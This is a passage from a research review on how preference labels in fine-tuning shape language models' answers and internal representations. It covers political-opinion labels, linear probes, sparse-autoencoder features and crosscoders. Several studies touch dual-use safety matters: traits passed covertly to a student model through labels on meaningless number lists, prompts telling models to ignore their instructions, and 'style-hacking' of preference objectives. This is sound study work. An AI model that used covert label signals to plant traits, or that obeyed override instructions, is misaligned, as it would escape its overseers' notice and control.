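Liu and colleagues also tested whether new labels could undo the effects of old ones. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a version of Llama on each of the eleven mixtures of party answers, from all Republican to all Democratic, and then trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought every version close to equal agreement with the two parties, while DPO on balanced labels left the versions close to their earlier levels of agreement.

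The DPO loss predicts this. When labels conflict, the average update towards the Democratic answer is proportional to $p - \sigma(\beta m)$, where $p$ is the share of Democratic labels and $m$ is the margin in favour of the Democratic answer. The margin measures change since DPO began, so it starts at 0, and balanced labels produce no average update whichever answer the model already prefers. Supervised fine-tuning has no such reference point, so if a model almost always gives the Republican answer, the Democratic targets have a high loss and training moves the model towards them.

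The same formula gives the mixture of labels that would end in a tie. If the model starts with odds of $R$ to 1 for the Republican answer, $m$ has to reach $\ln R$, and the push stops there when

$$p = \sigma(\beta \ln R).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the study, it takes about 61 per cent Democratic labels to offset starting odds of 99 to 1, and 70 per cent to offset odds of about 4,800 to 1. The Llama version trained only on Republican answers stayed Republican with up to 60 per cent Democratic labels, became neutral at 70 per cent and turned Democratic at 80 per cent. This fits the calculation if its starting odds were in the thousands, though three passes over the data may not have been enough for training to converge.

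That version stayed Republican under GRPO with all eleven mixtures, including the one that rewarded only Democratic answers. GRPO compares the rewards of the answers a model has just generated, and if all eight are Republican, their rewards barely differ. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for GRPO's weaker effects in general. Their version of GRPO had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a penalty can't be the cause. PPO also learns from a model's own answers, and a shortage of opposing answers may be part of the reason it had so little effect in *Value Drifts*. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to PPO's penalty, and they found larger changes when they weakened it.

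Two models can give similar answers after different training, so Liu and colleagues tested how easily each could be made to change its answers. For every base model, they compared 297 saved versions on the party questions. The first training stage used only Republican, only Democratic or balanced answers, and one or two further stages followed. They tried five ways of getting each version to switch to the other party's answers and counted how often it did.

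The table shows three of the five interventions for Llama versions that were trained in two stages and ended up favouring Democratic answers. The first column of figures is for prompts telling the model to ignore its instructions and give the Republican answer. The second is for halving the last stage's change to the weights. The third is for brief fine-tuning on 40 Republican answers to other questions.

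| Preference after the first stage | Instruction to switch | Last change halved | 40 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that began as Republican resisted the instruction best, although following it meant returning to their earlier answers. A hidden Republican preference would have made them resist it less. A more likely explanation is that models taught early on to answer firmly may be less affected by an added instruction. Supervised fine-tuning on one party's answers left models almost certain of their choices, while balanced answers left them nearly undecided. The study did not compare models of equal confidence, so this explanation remains a guess.

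Changing the weights gave different results. Halving the last change undid many reversals, which is unsurprising because the earlier Republican training was still there in full. The 40 new examples are better evidence that some of that training survived. Among models with three stages, they flipped 83 per cent of answers when the preference had started Republican and become Democratic, compared with 28 per cent when it had been Democratic throughout.

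Reversals made by DPO were also less stable than those made by supervised fine-tuning. Halving the last change flipped 94 per cent of answers after DPO and 38 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, and that alone may explain the difference.

Only one of the five interventions used hidden states. The researchers averaged the difference between Llama's activations for Democratic and Republican answers at layer 16 of 32, then added the resulting direction while the model answered new questions. Among the Democratic models, this flipped 30 per cent of answers in those that started neutral, 8 per cent in those that had been Democratic throughout and 5 per cent in those that started Republican. Each model had its own direction, and the study did not compare these directions or measure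 how the answers were arranged at any layer.

### Labels on meaningless numbers

In the experiments on opinions, a reader could see what the labels favoured. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used pairs in which nobody could. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the student, continued short lists of numbers, giving five continuations for each list. A second copy acted as the judge, and the researchers told it that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. Each continuation $c$ then received the score

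$$\Delta s(c) = \ln p(c \mid \text{loves cats}) - \ln p(c \mid \text{neutral}),$$

which measures how much more likely the judge found those numbers when it had been told to love cats. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer.

After training on these pairs, the student answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows how much its preference for cats changed, compared with a control student whose judge had no favourite. The figures come from the normalized log-probabilities of the answers.

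| Training | Original labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | +2.13 | −4.44 | 6.57 |

In the DPO row, both students trained on the same pairs of number lists, and only the preference labels differed. Training on the original labels raised the student's preference for cats above the control's, and training on the swapped labels lowered it below the control's. In the supervised row, the two students trained on different lists, because the only way to change the label is to change the target text.

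The judge provides more than the label, which is the one bit per pair that Magistrali and colleagues describe. It also chooses which two of the five continuations form the pair, and an ordered choice of two from five carries up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. The swap still isolates the label's bit, because it reverses the label after the judge has picked the pair.

The effect was less reliable for some animals than others, and weakest for pandas. The researchers got the most consistent results when they replaced the judge's full prompt with "Produce numbers". The student and judge were also copies of the same model, which earlier work on the phenomenon had found to help. The study shows that preference labels can change a student's answers on subjects far from the training data, so an analysis of only how the student represents numbers might miss the change. Because the study measured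 only answers, it does not show what the labels changed in the student's hidden states.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when the teacher and student models came from different families. They trained pairs of Llama models towards opposite groups and had them answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families then learned to reproduce those answers. On the opinion questions used to train the teachers, the students of opposite teachers showed a consistent but small difference, averaging between 1.5 and 5.6 points, compared with about 63 between the teachers. Option numbers may again have contributed, because the teachers' training had strongly changed how often they answered "1" on the common-sense questions.

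### The same labels on different base models

Liu and colleagues found that the choice of base model made little difference when DPO directly followed balanced supervised fine-tuning, as we would expect if preference labels fixed the outcome. The table shows by how many percentage points each model exaggerated the majority in its party labels, averaged over the mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent, excluding the balanced one.

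| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

The models differed much more when GRPO was involved. GRPO trains each model on its own answers, so two base models that initially answer differently soon receive different training data, even with the same rewards. GRPO results also depend more on chance. For Qwen and OLMo, agreement scores typically varied by about 6 points between random seeds after GRPO, compared with 1 or 2 points after DPO.

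After GRPO on balanced data, all three models agreed about equally with the two parties, but they reached that balance in different ways. Qwen and Llama didn't strongly favor either party's answer on most questions. OLMo sided with Democrats on some questions and Republicans on the rest, with near certainty in its answers.

Base models also differed in how well they could be brought back to neutrality. Each model had eleven versions, each first trained on a different mixture of party answers, and the researchers looked for a final mixture that would restore equal agreement. When DPO came first and GRPO last, no mixture worked for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. When DPO came last, no mixture worked for 3 Llama versions and 7 Qwen versions, but every OLMo version could be rebalanced. OLMo was thus the hardest model to rebalance when GRPO came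 last and the easiest when DPO did.

Training history had a more consistent effect. In all three families, prompts worked best on models with a neutral start, and changes to the weights worked better when later training had altered an early preference than when it had kept it. Steering did not follow a consistent pattern. In Qwen, it flipped 29 per cent of answers when later training had kept an early preference and 16 per cent when it had changed it. In OLMo, the figures were 11 and 37 per cent. The steering result is the only one in the study that depends directly on hidden states, and it generalizes worst from one base model to another. The base models may represent these opinions differently, but the study tested steering at only one layer and one strength, which is too little to establish that.

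The researchers also started from the instruction-tuned versions of the three models. Supervised fine-tuning gave nearly the same agreement scores as before, with an average difference of 0.02. The scores differed more after DPO and GRPO, especially when most labels were Republican. The instruction-tuned models already showed stronger preferences than base models after balanced fine-tuning, and DPO measures changes relative to the starting model.

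These results do not show whether the base models had political leanings before they were trained on the labels. When tested, the base models picked the first option at least 95 per cent of the time, so their answers do not reveal any. A probe might have found the two parties' positions in their hidden states, but Liu and colleagues did not train one.

Reward models also show the influence of their base models. In January 2026, Brian Christian and colleagues reported a comparison of ten reward models built on Llama or on Gemma, Google's open model family. The Llama reward models favoured words about agency (the pursuit of one's own goals), while the Gemma ones favoured words about communion (connection with other people). Because published reward models also differ in their preference data, the researchers trained their own on identical data. The difference appeared again, though it shrank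 with more training data.

Those results concern scores, but a reward model computes its scores from hidden states. Preference pairs mostly compare long answers and rarely indicate whether "freedom" should score higher than "love". When the labels don't determine the ranking, it can depend on how the base model already represents the words. More comparisons would determine more of these rankings, which would explain why more data narrowed the gap.

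### Comparing hidden states after relabelling

Yang and colleagues changed the labels on photographs and then examined how the hidden states were arranged. None of these studies did the same with language models. To do so, researchers would train several copies of one base model on identical preference pairs in the same order, changing only which answer was marked as chosen. They would then run the same new text through every copy and compare the hidden states layer by layer.

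Swapped labels would make one calculation especially useful. Let $\Delta^{+}_{\ell}(x)$ be the change in the hidden state for text $x$ at layer $\ell$ after training on the original labels, and $\Delta^{-}_{\ell}(x)$ the change after training on the swapped ones. Each change is then the sum or difference of two parts:

$$\text{shared} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta^{+}_{\ell} + \Delta^{-}_{\ell}\big), \qquad \text{label-dependent} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta^{+}_{\ell} - \Delta^{-}_{\ell}\big).$$

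If the hidden state moves by (5, 1) under the original labels and by (5, −1) under the swapped ones, the shared part is (5, 0) and the label-dependent part is (0, 1). Comparing only the first model with its base model would show a change of about 5.1 units, almost all of it unrelated to which answers people preferred. Li and colleagues found an offset in both chosen and rejected answers, which is a reason to expect a large shared part. Training with several random seeds for each set of labels would show how much of the label-dependent part is due to chance.

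Swapping the labels alone can't show whether labels determine which property organizes the hidden states, because both versions concern the same property. A test of this would need pairs that differ in two independent properties, such as stance and length, with the supportive answer longer in half of the pairs. The experiment could train one copy of the base model on labels that favour the supportive answer, another on labels that favour the longer answer, and a third on random labels. Probing the base model and every copy for stance would help show whether the labels created that distinction or selected one already there.

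Much of the material for this experiment exists. Liu and colleagues keep the pairs fixed while changing the labels, and they say they will release their data and training code. The experiment would have to randomize the order of the options, because otherwise a change in how a model represents the numeral 2 could be mistaken for a change in how it represents politics. Repeating the experiment on a second base model and comparing the two models with RSA would then test whether the same labels produce the same geometry.

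## Reading preferences from the activations of existing models

Comparing copies of a language model trained on different labels requires training those copies for the purpose, but anyone with an existing model's weights can feed it text and read its hidden states. Researchers have therefore probed models before and after preference training to see whether training on the labels creates the distinction between better and worse answers or selects one the model already represented.

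### Chosen and rejected answers in pretrained models

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran this test on models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model a prompt followed by either the chosen or the rejected answer, and trained linear probes on 500 labelled pairs to distinguish the two. People picked the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, while AI models rated the answers in UltraFeedback and Nectar, another public dataset.

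Each cell in the table gives the percentage of new pairs in which the chosen answer got the higher score, first for the pretrained model and then after preference training. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 62.6 → 62.8 | 77.7 → 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 60.2 → 62.3 | 79.0 → 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 62.1 → 60.0 | 75.3 → 76.3 |

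The probes worked on all three pretrained models. Later training raised the probes' accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, well within the margins of error of 1.5 to 4 points. The models might have seen Nectar's labels in their pretraining text, so Galatolo and Beloucif also probed Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar. Accuracy was still 78.3 per cent.

In the pretrained models, the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers mostly overlapped, but their averages differed. After the later training stages, the distance between the averages was up to 40 per cent greater. This is roughly what we would expect if training on labels picks out an existing distinction and enlarges it. However, the comparison is between pretrained and fully trained models, so it doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

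Galatolo and Beloucif also report a standardized distance of 2.6 to 3.8 between the averages, well above the 0.8 that statisticians usually call large. If the two groups formed bell curves that far apart along a single line, a classifier could sort about nine in ten answers correctly. This distance must therefore depend on how the calculation combines thousands of dimensions, so the probe accuracies are a better guide to how separable the answers are.

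They argue that the probes come close to the accuracy limit on HH-RLHF, because annotators agree with one another only about 63 per cent of the time. The limit may well be higher. If the same share $q$ of people prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two people agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 0.63 when $q$ is about 0.75. A probe that always picked the more popular answer would then match about 75 per cent of the labels. The limit falls to 63 per cent only if people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on all the others.

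A small model may also fail to use what a linear probe can read from its activations. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B which answer was better, it did no better than chance on any of the three datasets. A probe can also understate what a larger model can work out. Gemma 3 4B picked the preferred answer in 85 per cent of Nectar pairs, more than the probe did.

### Preferences from other groups of people

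Later training had the opposite effect on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the users' location and age. The averages of chosen and rejected answers were again distinct in the pretrained models, but much closer or no longer distinguishable in the standard fine-tuned versions. They conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those a model was trained to satisfy, and that aligned models make poor judges for other populations.

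"Erases" is probably too strong, because the evidence is the distance between two averages. Part-of-speech training on BERT also narrowed the gaps between prepositions' functions, but a probe could still identify most of those functions. Comparing probe accuracy on PRISM before and after fine-tuning would be a better test. The result does suggest that the direction in which training changes the geometry depends on whose preferences researchers measure.

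Galatolo and Beloucif trained and tested each probe within a single dataset, so their results don't show whether there is a general direction for "better answer" or a different direction for each dataset. Finding out would require training a probe on one dataset, for example HH-RLHF, and testing it unchanged on others, such as Nectar and PRISM.

### What a linear probe can't settle

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) asked whether a model represents preference as a property of each answer or as a comparison between two answers. Kirin mainly studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a fine-tuned model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times.

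A linear probe trained on the difference between the two answers' hidden states in 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs picked the preferred answer in 61.5 per cent of 8,000 new pairs. A second probe was trained to label single answers as chosen or rejected. Comparing its scores for the two answers identified the preferred one in 60.8 per cent of the same pairs. The 0.7-point gap between the probes was too small to distinguish from chance.

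A large difference would not have shown that the model stores comparisons either. If the first probe has weights $w$, its score for answers A and B is

$$w \cdot (h_A - h_B) = w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B.$$

The probe therefore scores each answer separately and subtracts one score from the other, as the second probe does. The two differ only in how they learn $w$. Separate scores can't represent circular preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so rock would have to score higher than itself.

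A nonlinear network can represent such patterns, so Kirin trained two small ones. One scored each answer separately and was right in 64.9 per cent of pairs. The other read both answers together and was right in 65.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the result was inconclusive under a rule fixed before the test.

Always picking the longer answer was right in only 51.8 per cent of pairs, so the probe must have relied on more than which answer was longer. It could still have used length in more complicated ways, for example by favouring long answers to some requests and short answers to others.

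The first version of the paper reported much higher accuracies, 95.2 per cent for a small trained network and 84.5 per cent for a linear probe. Kirin later traced both to errors in the tests. The network had learned to favour whichever answer came first, and the test always put the preferred answer first. With the order reversed, its accuracy fell from 94.9 to 19.2 per cent. The linear probe's test set contained mirror images of its training examples. A second version of the paper understated the accuracy because it cut long conversations at a fixed length. This removed the final answers from nearly 8 per cent of pairs, so the two conversations in each of those pairs could not be told apart.

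Kirin also compared Ouro models at different stages of training, using the second version's method, which gave figures several points too low. The probe scored 55.5 per cent on the base model, 56.5 per cent on the Thinking version, and 57.0 per cent on a version trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Only the difference between the base model and the reinforcement-learning version was distinguishable from chance. As in the other model families, most of what the probe could read was already present in the base model.

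### What the labels reward

People may prefer an answer for many different properties, and a probe could succeed by detecting any of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for these properties in seven preference datasets without choosing them in advance. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's text embedding, a vector that summarizes its content, from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then represented each difference with about four of 32 features, and a language model described each feature in words.

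The table shows how each feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points, with word count held constant. LMArena is a website where people compare chatbots. Community Alignment contains answers that a model wrote to reflect diverse values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
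| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

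These features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. Preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting were consistent across the datasets, but other preferences conflicted. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and refusing a harmful request helped in HH-RLHF but hurt on LMArena. A single direction for "better answer" might therefore transfer between datasets where it depends on relevance or formatting, but it would rank answers to many harmful requests incorrectly.

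The study provides little evidence about whether people reward agreement with the user. The closest feature is a critical stance that emphasizes harms, which Movva and colleagues call anti-sycophantic. Reddit users preferred answers with this feature, while Community Alignment annotators preferred answers without it. But a critical answer can still agree with the user, for example by criticizing a holiday plan the user also dislikes. Detecting agreement requires comparing the answer with what the user said, and the embeddings covered only the answers. A method that also represented the prompt would have a better chance of detecting it.

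A feature can also predict choices for reasons that have little to do with what people value. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability made an answer 34 points less likely to be chosen, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. Movva and colleagues looked through the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model trained on these labels might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

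They also changed the labels directly. A reward model trained on LMArena chose the safe answer only 8.9 per cent of the time on a safety test where guessing would give 25 per cent. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly favoured not refusing, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, while its scores on other skills stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a small group of labels can control a particular behaviour, but the researchers measured the reward model's choices, not its hidden states.

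### Reward scores built from sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that uses a sparse autoencoder to convert a language model's hidden state into sparse features. The reward is the sum of the features' activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. Features associated with preferred answers included one for calculations and programming and another for privacy, respect and responsible communication. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from examples, so they are an incomplete guide to what activates each feature.

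*SparseRM* (2025) selected the features of Gemma-2-9b-it that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four of the top ten seemed related to whether a statement was correct, with the descriptions "WRONG, untrue remarks", negation or disagreement, joking, and concluding statements. *SparseRM* takes this as evidence that the model judges correctness internally. The negation feature might also be a shortcut, since a true answer to such a question often begins by denying the misconception. Gemma-2-9b-it is instruction-tuned, so the result does not show whether the base model had these features.

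### Style features in preference training

Features that predict a label may differ from those a model uses to fit it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested this by making features the only thing that preference training could change. They froze Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, both instruction-tuned, and trained a small network, or adapter, to strengthen or weaken sparse-autoencoder features at one layer:

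$$h' = h + \sum_i v_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is the amount the adapter adds or subtracts for the current token. The researchers trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss. A language model then sorted the features into "alignment" features, such as honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as punctuation and list formatting. To measure how much each group contributed, the researchers set $v_i$ to zero for every feature in that group and recomputed the loss. A lower loss means a better fit to the labels.

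| Model | No adapter | Full adapter | Without alignment features | Without style features | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 |
| 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style features undid more than half of the improvement, while switching off the alignment features had little effect. The average style feature had about 37 times as much effect as the average alignment feature in the 2B model, and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". The term fits the 9B model less well, because its adapter kept more than half of its improvement with both groups switched off. Features outside both groups must have produced much of that improvement.

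When retrained without access to style features, the 9B adapter reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, but the 2B adapter reached only 3.90. The larger model's adapter could therefore fit the labels nearly as well without style. Training used style when it was available, perhaps because style was easier to learn. This agrees with Im and Li's finding that models learn the more distinguishable behaviours first.

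However, the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary preference training. The adapters nearly destroyed the models' ability to write. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent. Google had also trained both models earlier, so they may have had less to learn about honesty and safety from the labels. The dictionary of features was fixed, so the adapters could not have created new features.

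### Features that appear after chat training

A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version can suggest which features are new. Each feature has a single activation $f$ for a given text but a separate direction in each model, $d^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d^{\mathrm{chat}}$. If the base direction shrinks to zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's hidden states, and chat training appears to have added it.

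Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such features can be false. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To keep the number of active features small, the usual method adds a penalty for each one:

$$f \left(\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

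This penalty produces false chat-only features in two ways. First, it can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's hidden state and 0.15 to the base model's, and training minimizes the squared error plus 0.4 times the length of each direction. The best length is the true contribution minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.8, and the base direction has length zero.

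The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept into two features. One feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $f(1+1) = 2f$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that activate on the same texts have a combined penalty of $f(1+0) + f(0+1)$, which is also $2f$. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

One check for features wrongly labelled chat-only measures how well each feature's chat direction, rescaled by the best constant, explains the base model's hidden states. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only failed it. Another method, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. Splitting a concept then uses two of those activations where a shared feature would use one, and nothing pushes weak directions toward zero. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the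 check.

Several of these features concern matters that often affect preference labels. Some responded to specific reasons to refuse, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks that stereotype a group. Others responded when the user stated something false, asked for a certain length, or left out necessary information. One was much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?".

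To test whether the features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features most specific to the chat model reduced the gap to the chat model's predictions by 50 per cent, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. But over full answers, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its features together, so a list of new features leaves out much of what chat training changed.

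About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's hidden states at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the most specific half of the features. So some of the features may reflect the chat format as much as any judgement about good answers.

The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates on different texts. Suppose the base model uses a direction for "illegal" when it processes crime reports, and the chat model also uses it when a user asks for help with a burglary. On the burglary request, only the chat model's hidden state contains that direction, so the crosscoder may list it as chat-only. Similarly, Galichin and colleagues rebuilt Gemma's refusal direction from features in the base model's dictionary. The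 two results are compatible if chat training mostly connected existing directions to new situations.

### Released pairs of models

A released chat model usually differs from its base model in supervised fine-tuning and chat format as well as preference labels, and developers rarely publish all the data they used. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had larger hidden states overall, and a similar change in other models could account for part of the growing distance between chosen and rejected answers. Open families such as OLMo would allow a cleaner comparison because their developers release a model after each training stage. Researchers could run the same probe immediately before and after preference training, on pairs matched for length and format.

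Outside researchers mostly cannot study the largest commercial models this way, because the developers sell access to outputs and keep the weights private. Wang and colleagues could examine persona features in GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. Galatolo and Beloucif, Kirin, Ferrao and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues studied models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their findings may not hold for much larger models, since the dominance of style features had already weakened considerably between 2 and 9 billion parameters.
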